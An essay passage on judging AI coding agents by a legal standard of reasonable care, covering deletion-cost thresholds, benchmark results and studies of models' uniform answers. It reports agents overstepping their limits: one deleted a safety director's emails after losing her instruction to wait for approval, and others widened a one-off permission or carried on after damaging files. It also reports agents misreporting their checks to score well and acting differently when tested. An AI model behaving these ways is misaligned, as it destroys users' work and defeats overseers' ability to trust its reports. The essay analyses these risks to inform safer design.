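Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked for numbers instead. They put 25 questions to 26 models, 20 times each, and to 500 people, about half of whom gave ideal rather than reasonable amounts. The models' answers mostly stayed within the human range but were much more uniform. Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, nearly all the models answered 24 hours. They also tended to favour companies and the government:

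| Reasonable amount | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on an ex-employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

Overall, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these patterns preliminary. They gave the models no context and told them to answer without reasoning, and the newest models they tested were from 2025. A current model that reasons through a full set of facts might do better.

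### Deleting the old results

Suppose a scientist tells a coding agent to delete a folder of old results, and the agent finds that a script she edited yesterday still reads some of the files. A rule to carry out every clear instruction would make the agent delete them anyway, while a rule to confirm every deletion would make it interrupt her all day about temporary files. A developer could add an exception for files that a recent script reads, but would then need another for a colleague's files and another for the only copy of a photograph. Under a standard of reasonable care, the agent can handle all of these cases by considering how likely the loss is, how bad it would be, and how much a question would interrupt the user.

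Some developers combine the two approaches. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions that require an agent to confirm deletions unless the user has asked for more autonomy. The agent must also investigate unfamiliar files first, because they may be the user's work in progress, but the instructions don't specify how much investigation is enough.

Suppose an interruption costs the scientist $2 of her time and losing a file she still needs costs $500. If p is the chance that she needs the file, deleting it permanently costs p × $500 on average. The agent should therefore ask whenever p is above 2/500, or 0.4%.

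It could instead move the file to the trash, where she can restore it for 30 days. Suppose restoring it costs her $10, but one time in ten she notices too late. Trashing a file she needs then costs 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $500 = $59 on average, and the threshold for asking rises to 2/59, or about 3.4%.

| Chance the file is still needed | Delete permanently | Move to trash | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
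| 0.1% | $0.50 | $0.06 | $2 |
| 2% | $10 | $1.18 | $2 |
| 20% | $100 | $11.80 | $2 |

Yesterday's script puts these files near the bottom row, so the agent should ask, and one question can cover all of them. But people who get many such questions stop reading them. If she approves without reading half the time, asking and then deleting permanently costs $2 + $50 = $52 per file, more than using the trash without asking. Asking and then using the trash costs $7.90, so the agent should keep the files recoverable even after she says yes.

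Recovery depends on someone noticing the loss. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging users' files. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the reports that recorded their awareness, and only later in 10%. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Agents can also lose track of what a user has authorised. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta. She said the agent had dropped her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. An agent can also apply a permission more broadly than the user intended. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user who is asked to confirm the deletion of one to-do file replies "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent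 then saves a note that the user prefers action without confirmation, which could affect files the user never had in mind.

### No answer key

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios of this kind. Many came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether a deletion went to the trash or was permanent. The models went ahead less often when the action was irreversible, with drops of 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Three computer-science students supplied the reference answers. The models went ahead 20–59% of the time when most of the students would have held back, and held back 19–29% of the time when most of the students would have gone ahead.

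Three of the models also scored 97% or more on a test of following explicit written rules. A developer can therefore train and check a model against a rule much more easily than against a standard. The students disagreed on about half of the scenarios, although they had similar backgrounds, so their majority view is an unreliable target for training.

Rane accepts that nobody can neatly quantify reasonable behaviour in advance. She also warns that what counts as reasonable varies between places. For example, an American system that looks for poachers in drone footage of African parks might flag a farmer who is protecting his livestock from predators.

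Part of this disagreement concerns values that a user can supply. If the scientist is working to a deadline and an interruption costs her $20, the threshold for permanent deletion rises from 0.4% to 4%, and she could tell the agent about that cost. But she cannot decide how bad it would be for her colleague to lose files. For those files, the developer needs a default that the colleague could also accept, and a firm rule against permanent deletion without the colleague's consent may be better than a standard.

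### Looking careful

Arbel, Pochampally, and Patel and colleagues all tested existing models, and none trained a model to take more care. Developers often refine a model by having people or another model score its outputs, but the scorer sees the agent's report, not that someone finds a file missing three months later. An agent could earn a high score by writing that it had checked whether anything used the files, even if it hadn't. Kolt and colleagues warn of "deceptive legal alignment", in which a system does well on legal tests but breaks the law in ways that are hard to detect. They also cite evidence that models can recognise safety tests.

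A good score can be weak evidence of reasonable care even without deception. Pochampally's simple keyword rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. All ten models also stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of that gap may be harmless, because a model choosing its own action could pick a milder one.

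Negligence law judges conduct rather than sincerity, so an agent that always asked when it should would be taking reasonable care, whatever produced the behaviour. Developers can therefore score an agent on what it does and ignore how it describes its work. For example, they could build test computers where they know which files are needed, then deduct $2 for each question the agent asks and $500 for each needed file it loses.

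Real use provides a further check. If the agent moves files to the trash, the number that users restore gives a minimum count of its mistakes. A much higher error rate than in the tests would suggest that the agent behaves differently in real use. This check works for common errors such as lost files, but it would not expose an agent that handled files well for years and misbehaved only when the stakes were much higher.

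### One decision, ten million times

Most precedents about reasonable care concern a person who made a particular decision once, or at most a few thousand times in a career. Kolt and colleagues accept that conduct harmless in a person may be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Perfect obedience to the law could also cause trouble, because a driverless car that never broke the speed limit would not speed even in a medical emergency.

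The threshold for asking stays at 0.4% even over ten million deletions, because repetition multiplies the cost of asking and the expected loss equally. But repetition can make a one-off precaution worthwhile. Suppose a program has no trash folder, and adding one would cost $50,000. An office worker who permanently deletes 1,000 files a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each time of losing $500 of work, causes an expected loss of $500 a year, which is too little to justify building the folder for her. An agent that deletes ten million files a year with the same care causes an expected loss of $5m a year, so its developer should build it. A precedent based on the office worker would therefore set too low a standard for the developer.

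Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Unlike a thousand office workers, who will misjudge different files, one model may misjudge the same kind of file in a thousand offices on the same afternoon. The uniform answers about landlords suggest that even different models could make the same mistake.

Human precedents can still serve as a minimum for each decision, as Rane would use them. The developer also owes care for the pattern of decisions across all its users. It should count losses across every office, pay for precautions that no single office could justify, and release each new version to a few offices first. That way, if a new version wrongly treats a kind of file as disposable, ten offices lose their files instead of a thousand.
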